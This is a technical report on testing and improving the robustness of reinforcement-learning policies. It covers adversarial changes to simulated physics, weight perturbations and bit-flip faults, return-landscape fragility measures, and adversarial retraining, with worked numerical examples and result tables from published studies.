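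Walker2d ended up with its right thigh and lower leg almost 5% too long and its left ones about 4 to 5% too short, while its feet hardly changed length. The thickness attack gave the Humanoid a larger head on a mostly thinner body, and it toppled backwards. Changing one part at a time could not have produced either combination.

When an optimizer keeps the lowest of thousands of noisy averages, that average is low partly by chance. Azakami and colleagues avoided this bias by measuring the final shapes again over at least 1,000 new simulations. They don't report results for random shape changes of the same size, so the 82% could mean either that the search found a rare weakness or that this walker falls with most 5% changes. Differential evolution also tends to converge on one region where the policy fails, so it can miss others.

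Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did include a random baseline. They changed masses and moments of inertia by up to 10% (32 numbers in HalfCheetah, 20 in Hopper), and road friction and bumps in the driving simulator TORCS. Their attacker was itself a DDPG agent, which proposed changes to the physics and earned more the closer they brought the robot to a chosen bad state, such as a hopper lying overturned. The results are distances to that state, so lower is better for the attacker:

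| Task | Random search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The learned search hit the target almost exactly in Hopper but gained only modestly in the other two. Both searches had the same limit on the size of the changes, but the main text doesn't report how many simulations either used, so part of the gap may come from running more simulations. The results also measure how close each search came to its target rather than the return, and causing a particular kind of failure is harder than just making the robot fail.

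### Following a gradient

With dozens of constants, it helps to know in which direction the return falls. Finite differences estimate this by moving each constant slightly up and down:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} \approx \frac{J(b+\delta) - J(b-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

Estimating the gradient this way takes 2n evaluations for n constants. Xiao and colleagues used the same formula on images, where one gradient takes 14,112 queries. Hopper has 20 constants, so one gradient takes only 40. In the example with k = 1.1 and δ = 0.01, the two costs are 1.0080 and 1.0125, and the gradient is about −0.22.

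Noise increases the number of episodes this takes. If the cost had a standard deviation of only 0.01 between episodes, the attacker would need about 40 episodes on each side to reduce the standard error to half the gradient. Using a larger δ helps, as does using the same random seeds on both sides.

A differentiable simulator delivers the gradient from a single episode. It tracks how each state depends on the constant. In the example, write z for the derivative of x with respect to b. Differentiating x′ = (1.2 − bk)x gives

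$$z' = (1.2 - bk)\,z - kx, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = \sum_t 2\,x_t z_t$$

With k = 1.1 and b = 1, the first values of x are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and those of z are 0, −1.1 and −0.22. The first terms of the sum are 0, −0.22 and −0.0044, so the gradient is about −0.224. This method doesn't require choosing a step size, but it does need a simulator written for automatic differentiation. It also works poorly for walking robots, because their motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground and because small effects can grow enormously over hundreds of steps.

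The third source is a critic that takes the constants as an input, Q(s, a, μ). Training it requires episodes at many values of μ, but afterwards its gradient with respect to μ can be computed without running any more. This is useful when an attacker repeatedly needs new gradients, as during adversarial training, and M2TD3, a training method covered in a later section, works this way. Training such a critic is rarely worthwhile for a single test of a finished policy. The critic also has no information about settings outside its training data. If the data in the example cover only b from 0.5 to 1.5, every cost in them is below 2, and the critic has no basis for predicting the infinite costs beyond that range.

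A more basic weakness of all three gradients is that they are local. With k = 1.1, the gradient at b = 1 is negative, so the attacker lowers b to raise the cost. The cost keeps rising until b reaches its lower limit of 0.25, where the cost is 6.93. The attacker reports this as the worst case and never tests values of b from 2.0 upwards, where the policy fails completely.

With k = 1.2, the attacker can't move from b = 1 because the gradient there is exactly zero, although the policy fails when b exceeds 1.83. Raising b by 1% has the same effect as making every action 1% stronger, which is also what raising k by 1% would do. Since 1.2 is already the best gain, neither change affects performance to first order. The same argument holds approximately for the motor power of a well-trained hopper, so a gradient taken at the default is a poor way to look for failures in actuator strength.

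Starting from several random settings and testing both ends of every range mostly solves this problem. In the example, two extra evaluations, at 0.25 and 2.5, would have been enough. Gradients are the best choice when there are many constants and the return varies smoothly, and the results should be checked in real episodes.

### Bounds, timing and combinations

The result can depend on the bounds, as it did with the three invented hopper policies. The policy with k = 1.1 passes if b may vary only from 0.5 to 1.5, because its cost never exceeds 1.73, but it fails if b may vary from 0.25 to 2.5.

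Good bounds come from measurements, such as how much a motor's torque varies between units or how heavy a load the robot will carry. Published bounds often have a weaker basis. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied Cart-Pole's push force from 5 to 15 around a default of 10, and Hopper's density by 25% either way. They chose all their ranges by hand so that a policy trained at the defaults would struggle in the inner range and fail in a wider one. These ranges are useful for comparing algorithms, but failing in them doesn't show that a policy is unsafe in practice. Azakami and colleagues justify their changes by citing rust, dirt and dents, which could plausibly alter a limb's thickness by a few per cent but could hardly lengthen one whole leg and shorten the other.

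Nakanishi and colleagues separate work on physics into added forces, constants that vary from episode to episode, and dynamics that change over time. An attacker who can change a constant at every step may cause a system to fail even if it works at each fixed setting. Suppose the state is two numbers, (p, q), and the constant has two possible settings, A and B. Under A, the next state is (2q, 0), and under B it is (0, 2p). Either setting, held constant, brings any starting state to zero within two steps. But an attacker who alternates B and A turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so the state quadruples every two steps.

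The alternating attack searches a much larger space, with up to 1,000 values per constant in a 1,000-step episode. It suits friction, which changes from one footstep to the next, but it is as unrealistic for a torso's mass as the rectangular opponent of robust MDPs. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an opponent usually makes the problem very hard or even impossible.

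Varying one constant at a time can have the opposite fault of making a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the growth factor of 1.2 in the example can also change. With k = 1.1, raising the growth factor to 1.6 gives a cost of 1.33, and halving b instead gives 1.73. Either change alone is harmless, but together they give c = 1.6 − 0.55 = 1.05, and x grows without limit.

### A brittle policy or an impossible task

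A low return at some μ does not by itself show that the policy is at fault. In the scalar example, the policy is at fault whenever b ≠ 0, because the gain k = 1.2/b would bring x to zero in one step. At b = 0, the actuator has no effect, so no policy can help.

For Mountain Car, an energy calculation gives the point at which the task becomes impossible. The gravity term corresponds to a potential energy of (0.0025/3)·sin(3x), and an engine of force F adds at most F times the distance driven. The longest run-up starts at the wall on the left, at x = −1.2, and the flag stands at 0.5. The car therefore needs

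$$F \ge \frac{0.0025}{3}\cdot\frac{\sin(1.5) - \sin(-3.6)}{1.7} \approx 0.00027$$

With less than about 27% of the default force of 0.001, no policy can get the car to the goal, however long the episode. A time limit raises this threshold.

Most tasks allow no such calculation, so the practical test is to compare the original policy with one trained at the μ that the search returned. The tester trains the new policy with the same algorithm and number of steps, then runs both policies at that μ. If the new one does well, the original was brittle. The difference between the two returns also measures the damage better than the drop from the nominal return does, because it excludes the loss that the harder physics would cause for any policy. Each setting requires a full training run, so the comparison makes sense only for the few settings that the search singles out.

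If the comparison policy fails too, the setting may be too hard, or the training may have failed. Packer and colleagues provide an example, although they trained one policy for a whole range of settings rather than one per setting. On the inner range of Hopper, a policy trained with PPO on that same range walked 20 metres in only 40% of episodes. A variant that concentrates on the worst episodes reached 81% on average, with large differences between runs, so at least a good part of PPO's failures came from the training rather than from settings that were too hard.

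Packer and colleagues' results on Mountain Car, where success means reaching the flag within 110 steps, look quite different. Three combinations of algorithm and training method, all with the same type of network, succeeded in 84.1, 84.1 and 84.9% of episodes on the inner range, with little variation between runs. Such close agreement suggests that the task itself limits the success rate, and the range does seem to include impossible settings. The parameter they call mass appears to be the gravity constant, because its default value is 0.0025. When it is at its maximum of 0.005, the car needs a force of at least 0.00054, but the range includes forces as low as 0.0005.

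Extreme parameter values aren't necessarily hard, and the wider range was, if anything, easier. Packer and colleagues found from a heat map that the largest regions of the "extreme" range had a strong engine, which let a policy trained at the defaults reach the flag in far fewer than 110 steps.

Schott and colleagues build the distinction into the attack itself. They call an attack α-reward-preserving if the best policy adapted to it could still earn

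$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where each Q is the value that an optimal policy for that environment would achieve. If the nominal value is 3,000, the strongest attack leaves 200 and α is 0.5, the attacker may use only perturbations under which 1,600 remains possible. Nobody knows these optimal values exactly in a task like Hopper, so in practice a trained network has to estimate them.

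Azakami and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy. A walker with legs of slightly unequal length can probably learn to walk, so brittleness is the likelier explanation for the 82% loss, but their experiment doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't show whether the robot's body or its policy is at fault, though they assume it is the body when they plan to design more robust body shapes.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) includes both controls, random changes and retrained policies. Wang and Liu changed the environment's starting state but not its physical constants. They used Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. The attacker may make up to three changes before the game starts, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The cooks observe these objects correctly,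 and every arrangement could also arise in normal play.

Wang and Liu's search uses recordings of ordinary games and needs no new ones. At each recorded step, they compute how strongly an extra object would lower the probability of the action the policy chose. They add this up for each possible placement, discard placements that were common in the recording, and combine the highest-scoring ones. The method assumes that the objects stay where they are and ignores chain reactions, which makes it faster but less accurate.

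On the layout called Cross, these were the average scores:

| Training | No change | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, extended | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| RADIAL, a defence against observation attacks | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Varied starting states | 391.7 | 173.3 | 90.8 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 |

Random placements alone reduced the ordinary agents' scores by 91%. The attack is stronger, but an adversary is hardly necessary to make these agents fail. Across all six layouts, random placements reduced their scores by between 74 and 96%.

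Retraining showed that the changed kitchens were still workable. Wang and Liu first trained a copy of the agent to act in the changed kitchens much as it had in the original one, because an agent that scores nothing gets no reward to learn from. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of original and changed starts. The random column is the fairest comparison, since its placements don't depend on the agent. The attack column is harder to judge, because the training included the five strongest placements the attack had found, and Wang and Liu don't say whether the test used new ones.

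## Measuring how a policy reacts to changes in its own weights

A policy network has too many weights for a grid search, so a tester picks a direction in weight space and measures how the return changes as the weights move along it.

### Three ways to move the weights

The simplest test adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For a network with d weights, the length of the change is about σ√d. This noise resembles the rounding errors of quantization. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, for example, storing them with 8 bits produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

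Another test changes the weights by running one more update of the training algorithm, which sets the size and direction of the change. Each update uses a different random batch of experience, so a tester can repeat the test from the same starting weights and get a different policy each time. The result matters to anyone who keeps training a robot after deployment, and to a developer who had no reason to stop training at one step rather than the next.

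A third test looks for a harmful direction. Training estimates the gradient of the return with respect to the weights in order to climb it, and an attacker can take a step of length r the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - r\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \eta(\pi_\theta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \eta(\pi_\theta) \rVert_2}$$

To first order, moving the weights a distance r directly against the gradient of the return η lowers the return by r‖∇η‖. A random step of the same length typically changes the return by only r‖∇η‖/√d, up or down, where d is the number of weights. For the DDPG actor with 126,000 weights, the random step's effect is about 355 times smaller, so a policy that tolerates random noise may still fail after a much smaller change chosen to lower the return.

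The gradient with respect to a policy's weights, like the gradients used on physical constants, can be close to zero when the policy is well trained, so an attacker needs several steps or a random start. Sharpness-aware training uses such harmful steps to train steadier policies. A later section covers this method and a theorem on flat rewards.

### Why raw distance misleads

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then restores the network's original function.

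Suppose a network has one hidden unit and outputs w₂w₁x for positive x. With weights of (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the output is x. Adding 0.1 to both weights changes the first network's output to 1.21x (1.1 × 1.1) and the second's to 2.02x (10.1 × 0.2). The second network looks far more fragile, although the two original policies are identical. Increasing each weight by 10% instead changes both outputs to 1.21x.

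Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, therefore scale the noise to the size of the weights. For each weight matrix or bias vector θ_ℓ, they draw Gaussian noise ξ_ℓ and set its length to a fraction ε of the length of θ_ℓ:

$$\tilde{\theta}_\ell = \theta_\ell + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta_\ell\rVert\,\frac{\xi_\ell}{\lVert\xi_\ell\rVert}$$

This cancels the rescaling of a whole layer, but it doesn't fully cancel the rescaling of individual units by different factors, because all units in a layer share one norm.

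Whether noise has a fixed size or scales with the weights can decide which training method looks more robust. In the experiments of Nisioti and colleagues, one method's weights grew by one to two orders of magnitude on tasks such as Cart-Pole, so noise of a fixed size would have made its policies look extremely robust. Networks with tanh units, however, lack the rescaling symmetry, so noise scaled to the weights would perturb larger weights more. On HalfCheetah, the PPO weights were eight times as large as those of a competing method, so Nisioti and colleagues used noise of the same size for every weight in tanh networks.

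A tester can also measure how often the perturbed network chooses a different action from the original in a fixed set of states, instead of using distance in weight space. This takes little computation because it needs no new episodes, but it counts a harmless change of action the same as a fatal one.

### What one more update does to a trained policy

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied the return landscape, their name for the function that maps a policy's weights to its return. They used Brax, a simulator with its own versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The physics and the policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so only the weights could cause differences in return.

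They collected 600 policies from three algorithms: PPO; TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics; and SAC, an actor-critic method that also rewards varied actions. They trained each algorithm 20 times and saved 10 checkpoints per run. From each checkpoint, they made 1,000 updated policies, each by a single update with a different batch, and ran each one for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The 1,000 returns form the original policy's post-update return distribution.

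To summarize the bad side of this distribution they defined the left-tail probability (LTP),

$$\text{LTP}_\alpha(Y) = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \alpha \cdot \text{mode}(Y)\,\right]$$

where Y is the return after an update and the mode is the most common return, taken from a histogram with 100 bins. With α = 1/2, the value they used, the LTP is the chance that one update leaves the policy with less than half its usual return.

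An invented example shows what LTP adds to the average return. Policy A has a return of 3,000 after every update. Policy B has a return of 3,140 after 95% of updates and 340 after the other 5%. Both average 3,000, but A has an LTP of zero and B has one of 5%. Rahn and colleagues found many pairs of real policies with similar average returns but very different tails. Many policies' returns collapsed like B's after some updates, in the worst cases after roughly 10% of them.

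In Hopper, they compared two SAC policies with similar returns, this time with 10,000 updates each. One moved with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its return distribution had a thick left tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and nearly all its returns were close to the mean. The two would look about equal in a benchmark table that lists only average returns.

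The LTP misses some failures. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that always falls over at once has an LTP near zero, because its return can hardly drop further. A policy that fails after most updates can also have a low LTP, since the failing return may then be the mode. Rare failures are hard to detect. If one update in 1,000 is fatal, a sample of 1,000 updates has a 37% chance of containing none. Comparisons between algorithms are less reliable than comparisons within one, because PPO's learning rate was almost nine times that of TD3 and SAC, so its updates probably moved the weights further.

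### Sudden missteps in a normal gait

A low return after an update could mean that the robot walks a little worse at every step, or that it walks normally and then falls. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues picked 10 TD3 policies per task whose distribution of returns after updates had a left tail. For each policy, they chose one successful update, with a return within 10% of the mean, and one failed update, with a return below half the mode. They then plotted the cumulative reward of one against that of the other.

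Nearly all the pairs started along the diagonal, with both robots earning reward at almost the same rate, until the failing robot abruptly stopped earning. In Walker2d it had fallen, which ended the episode. In HalfCheetah it got stuck in a position that earned little, though it sometimes recovered and ran on at full speed. The selection favours this pattern somewhat, since a robot that lost only 20% of its speed would not have counted as a failure. But a robot that was slow throughout could have counted as one, and the plots show hardly any such robots.

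A tester who watches the first seconds of an episode may therefore see nothing wrong with a policy whose weights have changed. The left tails remained when Rahn and colleagues started episodes of Ant and Walker2d from states the agents had visited during training, so the fixed starting state does not explain the failures. Policies for four Atari games also varied considerably after a single update, but their distributions had different shapes, and the LTP described them less well.

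### Moving a policy to a steadier region

Rahn and colleagues also tested mixtures of two policies' weights, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. The return often collapsed partway between policies from different training runs, but hardly ever did between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. Along a path within one run, the return could stay about level while the landscape changed from jagged to smooth, so a fragile policy may be connected to a steadier one that performs equally well.

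Without a known steadier policy to move towards, they let TD3 propose the direction and rejected bad proposals:

1. Sample many possible updates of the current policy, run an episode with each, and average the worst returns (the CVaR, with α = 10% working best).
2. Make one ordinary TD3 update.
3. Sample many possible updates of the new policy and compute their CVaR in the same way.
4. Keep the update if the new CVaR is no lower than the old one, apart from a small tolerance. Otherwise restore the old networks and replay buffer.

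The procedure used the CVaR instead of the LTP because a policy can reach a low LTP by always performing badly. After only 40 gradient steps, it had reduced the LTP more than ordinary TD3 had from the same starting policies, on average over the four Brax tasks.

With 1,000 samples per estimate, evaluating 40 proposals takes about 40,000 episodes, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot. Rahn and colleagues suggest that steadier policies might also cope better with other disturbances during deployment, but they don't test this with changed masses or noisy sensors.

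Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, try to get a similar effect more cheaply. They give PPO a distributional critic, which predicts the whole range of possible returns from a state instead of the average. During training they subtract a penalty when the predicted range has heavy tails (high kurtosis) or is lopsided (high skewness). This needs no trial updates. They trained ten agents per method on each of the four Brax tasks and measured the standard deviation of the return after a single update:

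| Task | PPO | Rejection procedure | Distributional critic only | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | **77** | 98 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | **58** | 142 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | **196** | 227 |
| HalfCheetah | **265** | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% in Hopper and Walker2d but raised it by 56% in HalfCheetah, where the rejection procedure also made results worse. The distributional critic alone did not help reliably, so the penalties must account for most of the gain.

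Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to how well PPO's ordinary critic tracks the variation in returns after updates. The correlation was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 in the other tasks, so PPO had less to gain from a correction in HalfCheetah. Four tasks are too few to test this explanation. A distribution with a long bad tail has negative skewness, so the printed skewness formula, which subtracts the skewness, rewards bad tails instead of penalizing them. The gains from that variant therefore need another explanation, unless the code differs from the formula. The standard deviation treats unusually good and unusually bad returns alike, so the table doesn't directly show that collapses became rarer.

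### A smooth training loss over a jagged return

Part of the instability could come from reinforcement learning itself, where the data and the critic keep changing. Behaviour cloning uses fixed data and no critic. It trains a network by supervised learning to copy an expert's actions, and its loss is the average difference between the network's actions and the expert's.

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) made it as easy as they could for a network to copy an expert policy. The expert was a deterministic SAC policy for MuJoCo's Walker2d, the network was large enough to represent it, and the training data were 1,000 expert episodes. During training, the loss fell smoothly, but the return swung widely, even from one gradient step to the next. They then took a good checkpoint, computed two gradients from random batches, and moved the weights in small steps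 along both directions. The loss changed almost linearly over this small region, while the return jumped erratically.

The scalar controller, x′ = (1.2 − k)x with the default actuator, shows how a harmless-looking error can grow. Suppose the expert uses k = 0.25, which multiplies x by 0.95 at each step, and two copies learn k = 0.15 and k = 0.35. Both copies are wrong by 0.1x on every state the expert visits, so their cloning losses are identical. But the first copy multiplies x by 1.05 at each step and the second by 0.85. After 100 steps from x = 1, x is 0.006 under the expert, 131 under the first copy and almost zero under the second.

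The loss compares single actions, but the return depends on a thousand consecutive actions, each of which changes the next state. Block and colleagues prove that in some systems, the possible drop in return grows exponentially with episode length even though the loss stays small.

Across 278 variations of the training, larger networks, other architectures and standard regularization did not remove the swings. Lower learning rates and larger batches helped but slowed training down. The most effective remedy was an exponential moving average of the weights,

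$$\tilde{\theta} \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\theta} + \gamma\,\theta$$

which updates a running average θ̃ after each training step and uses it as the policy. Random batches keep the weights θ jittering around a good solution, and if a region of failure lies close by, some of those movements end in it. Averaging cancels most of the jitter. It steadies the series of policies that training produces, but an averaged policy may still sit near the same region and fail after a rounding error of the wrong kind.

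Rahn and colleagues also cloned their TD3 policies, and the clones were no steadier on average than the originals. The clones reproduced the average returns well, with correlations from 0.75 in Hopper to 0.995 in HalfCheetah. They reproduced fragility less reliably, as the correlation between the LTPs of original and clone was 0.98 in HalfCheetah but only 0.22 in Walker2d. A clone can therefore copy a fragile walker's actions without copying its fragility, which suggests that fragility depends partly on how the network represents the gait.

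### Evolution strategies and policy gradients

Some training methods perturb the weights all the time. An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one network θ, tests many noisy copies θ + σε_i, and moves θ towards the copies that earned more. It thereby climbs the average return of the noisy copies,

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[\eta(\pi_{\theta + \sigma\epsilon})\right]$$

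so a high but narrow peak is worth little to it. PPO and TRPO add their randomness mainly to the actions and follow the gradient at a single point in weight space.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, added random noise to the weights of policies trained on the simulated Humanoid. Policies from ES lost significantly less return than policies from a policy-gradient method that solved the same task. They measured this loss as the drop in the noisy copies' median return relative to the undisturbed policy's return.

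Nisioti and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 on more tasks, using PPO, ES and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks of a population and mutates them. They count a task as solved if the policy's return is at least halfway from an untrained network's return to the best method's average. The neighbourhood width is the noise level ε at which half of 64 perturbed copies no longer solve the task. For the two tasks with tanh networks, the figures below instead compare how often the policy's actions changed when noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 was added to every weight. A value of 2 means that the neighbourhood is twice as wide as PPO's or, for the tanh networks, that the actions changed half as often as PPO's.

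| Task | Policy weights | ES relative to PPO | Genetic algorithm relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 386 | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 435 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Mountain Car | 371 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (finding a goal in a room) | 7,758 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 19,590 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Kinetix (physics puzzles seen as images) | 1,128,256 | 1.3 | 0.85 |

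The median lead of ES across the 13 versions of the first four tasks was 3.9. The size of the lead depends on the definition, but its existence does not depend on one favorable threshold. Requiring a return of 0.8 instead of 0.5 on the same scale gives 4.3, and waiting until 90% of the copies fail gives 2.2. The other definitions tested gave values up to 5.7.

ES's advantage shrinks or disappears on the larger networks. In HalfCheetah, raising the noise to 0.1 reduced ES's lead to between 1.05 and 1.35, and the gradient-based methods also earned more reward there. In Kinetix, a direct test on the return found no difference between ES and PPO. Noise of 0.02 made the policy fail a level it had solved in 6% of cases for ES and 7% for PPO. The network size, the type of unit and the task all change together in this comparison, so it can't show which of them matters.

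The genetic algorithm's result on Mountain Car supports the idea that noise during training widens the neighbourhood. On this task, Nisioti and colleagues used a variant that shrinks its mutations when the average network lags behind the population, and in all 40 runs the adjustable mutation size fell to its minimum of 0.00001. Selection then no longer tested the average network against larger changes, and its neighbourhood was only a third as wide as PPO's.

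Nisioti and colleagues also moved the PPO policies along the path that their training took next, because random noise might be an unfair test for a method that follows gradients. The policies failed after the same distance as in random directions. A more serious limitation is that all these agents had trained on sequences of changing tasks, which PPO handles poorly, so the ratios may be different for agents trained on a single fixed task. For the first four tasks, the comparison also counted only policies that solved their current task, which excluded 27% of the PPO checkpoints and 3% of the genetic algorithm's.

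### Random faults and chosen faults

Random tests can greatly underestimate the damage that deliberate memory faults can do. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues found that flipping about 11 to 17 selected bits was enough to ruin image classifiers with 8-bit weights, while flipping hundreds of random bits had little effect.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, report the same contrast for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, a policy with about 7 billion weights, had an 88% success rate on one set of simulated manipulation tasks. It failed in all 50 attempts after three selected bit flips, but still succeeded 80% of the time after 300 random ones. On three other sets of tasks, between one and five selected flips reduced its success rate to zero.

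Flow-matching policies, which build up each movement over several refinement steps, failed only after many more selected flips, roughly 100 to 300. Gao and colleagues emulated 100 flips in software on a real robot arm running such a policy. The arm succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with 14 without any change and 16 with random changes. They altered the stored numbers directly in all their tests, so the results measure how sensitive the policies are, not how easily an attacker could cause these faults in a working machine.

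## Training under observation attacks and testing on changed physics

Pattanaik and colleagues also continued training already trained agents under their gradient attack. These agents then earned more reward than ordinary ones over a wide range of physical constants, even though the physics never changed during training.

### The retraining procedure

For a DDQN agent, the procedure of Pattanaik and colleagues works like this:

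1. Train the agent in the ordinary way, with the default physics.
2. Start a new episode. At each step, run the gradient attack on the true state s to get a false observation s_adv.
3. Let the agent take the action with the highest Q-value at s_adv.
4. Apply that action in the true state s. The simulator returns a reward and the next true state.
5. Update the network with the usual DDQN rule.
6. Continue for as many steps as the original training took.

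For a DDPG agent, the actor network picks the action in step 3, and step 5 uses the DDPG rule. The attack works on the agent's current networks, so it changes as the agent learns.

The attacker tries 200 candidate observations each time. With every state variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the perturbation's length was limited to 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for HalfCheetah. A perturbation at the limit, spread evenly, moves each of Hopper's 11 numbers by about 0.9% of its range and each of HalfCheetah's 17 by about 1.2%. Pattanaik and colleagues don't give a limit for Cart-Pole or Mountain Car.

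The original training took 1 million steps in Hopper and 2 million in HalfCheetah. In the comparison, the ordinary and retrained agents had the same total number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

Pattanaik and colleagues present the procedure as a form of robust control based on the CVaR, the average return over the worst α per cent of environments. They argue that a deceived agent samples bad episodes directly and that the size of the attack corresponds to α, but they don't derive this correspondence. Their CVaR averages over different transition functions, whereas the retraining uses only one, and with a single environment the CVaR is the ordinary expected return.

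### Reading the heat maps

For each task, Pattanaik and colleagues drew one heat map for the ordinary agent and one for the retrained agent. Each point shows the average return over 100 episodes at one combination of environment parameters. They used four random seeds.

The Cart-Pole maps vary the cart's mass and the pole's length. Pattanaik and colleagues report a significant improvement across these settings. The main figure's colour scale makes the ordinary agent's returns look uniform, so the appendix repeats both maps with a finer scale.

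In Mountain Car, retraining helps around the diagonal of the map, where the engine has just enough power for the climb. It makes no difference on the side where the car is underpowered, and on the other side the engine is so strong that the car reaches the flag easily without retraining. This makes sense, because a better policy can help only where the task is possible but not trivial.

The Hopper and HalfCheetah maps also show higher returns for the retrained agents, but Pattanaik and colleagues don't describe where in the maps the gains occur. Their short 2018 conference version includes only the Mountain Car and Hopper maps.

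According to the maps' caption, returns were also high at the default parameters. If the retrained agents did better there too, the ordinary agents had not fully learned the original task, and some of the gain elsewhere may come from greater skill rather than robustness. Suppose an ordinary hopper earns 2,000 at the default mass and 1,000 with a heavy torso, while a retrained one earns 3,000 and 1,500. The retrained hopper earns more at both masses, but both policies lose half their return when the torso gets heavier.

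The range of the heat map matters for the same reason. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) scaled masses and friction much further than earlier work had, because its experiments showed that standard reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller changes. If ordinary policies can handle the whole range, a heat map mainly measures how well each policy performs the task in general.

### What goes into the replay buffer

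DDQN and DDPG learn from transitions stored in a replay buffer. The effect of adversarial retraining depends on whether the buffer holds the true state or the perturbed observation.

Suppose the pole in Cart-Pole leans slightly to the left. The attack makes it appear to lean to the right, so the agent pushes right and the pole tips further left. If the buffer holds true states, the agent learns that a push to the right is bad when the pole leans left. This is correct, and the agent would have learned the same from a random push. The DDQN update moves Q(s, a) towards

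$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right)$$

where Q_target is the slowly updated copy of the network. With true states in the buffer, nothing in this formula depends on the attack. The target assumes that the agent will read the next state s′ correctly and take the best action there. DDPG's critic makes the same assumption, and its actor moves towards the actions that the critic rates highest in the true states.

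Training therefore still optimizes the policy for default physics and accurate sensors. The attack changes only which actions the agent tries, so it works as exploration. It makes the agent take actions it rates poorly, which lead to states it would otherwise seldom visit.

Such exploration could well help when the physics changes. A network is most accurate in the kinds of states it has seen often. A hopper with a heavy torso may land lower and lean further than it did at the default mass, and an agent that has had to recover from bad actions during training is more likely to act well in those states. Better exploration would also explain a gain at the default parameters, which a more cautious policy would not.

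If the buffer holds false observations instead, the agent learns that pushing right can be bad even when the pole seems to lean right. Over time, it can learn actions that work reasonably well for all the true states that could have produced a given observation. This would actually be training for robustness to observation errors.

The pseudocode suggests that the replay buffer stores the true state, because it keeps s and s_adv as separate variables and passes s to the simulator. But the update line is only an instruction to follow the DDQN or DDPG algorithm and doesn't specify what the buffer stores, so only the original code could settle this.

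In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) ran a similar experiment with DQN on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Their attacker altered the game's images before they reached the agent, which presumably also stored the altered versions. The attack began when training had nearly converged and could change each pixel by up to 0.004.

When the attack altered 20 or 40% of the images, the agents' scores fell at first and then recovered. At 80 or 100%, the agents did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the buffer has to collect enough altered images before the agent can learn from them. The recovered agents played almost as well as the original agents when there was no attack, and better than them when an attack altered every image. This gain was against the same kind of perturbation as in training, and they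 didn't test changes to the games' physics.

### A learning rule that takes the attack into account

To prepare for an attack, an agent can assume during learning that someone will deceive it in the next state too. The *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, from 2019, contains a Q-learning rule of this kind. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, \min_{\tilde{s}' \in B(s')} Q(s', \tilde{a}'), \qquad \tilde{a}' = \arg\max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}', a')$$

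where B(s′) is the set of false observations within the attacker's budget. For each false observation, the rule finds the action that the agent would choose and looks up its value in the true next state. It then uses the lowest of these values. (If two actions tie for the highest Q-value, the rule assumes that the agent picks the worse one.)

The two bridges from the beginning of the report show the difference. Suppose that steering correctly is worth 10 on the narrow bridge and 8 on the wide one, that steering wrongly is worth 0 on the narrow bridge and 7 on the wide one, and that an attacker can cause either action on both bridges. Under the ordinary rule, the agent compares the best values, 10 and 8, and chooses the narrow bridge, but under the supplement's rule it compares the worst values, 0 and 7, and chooses the wide one.

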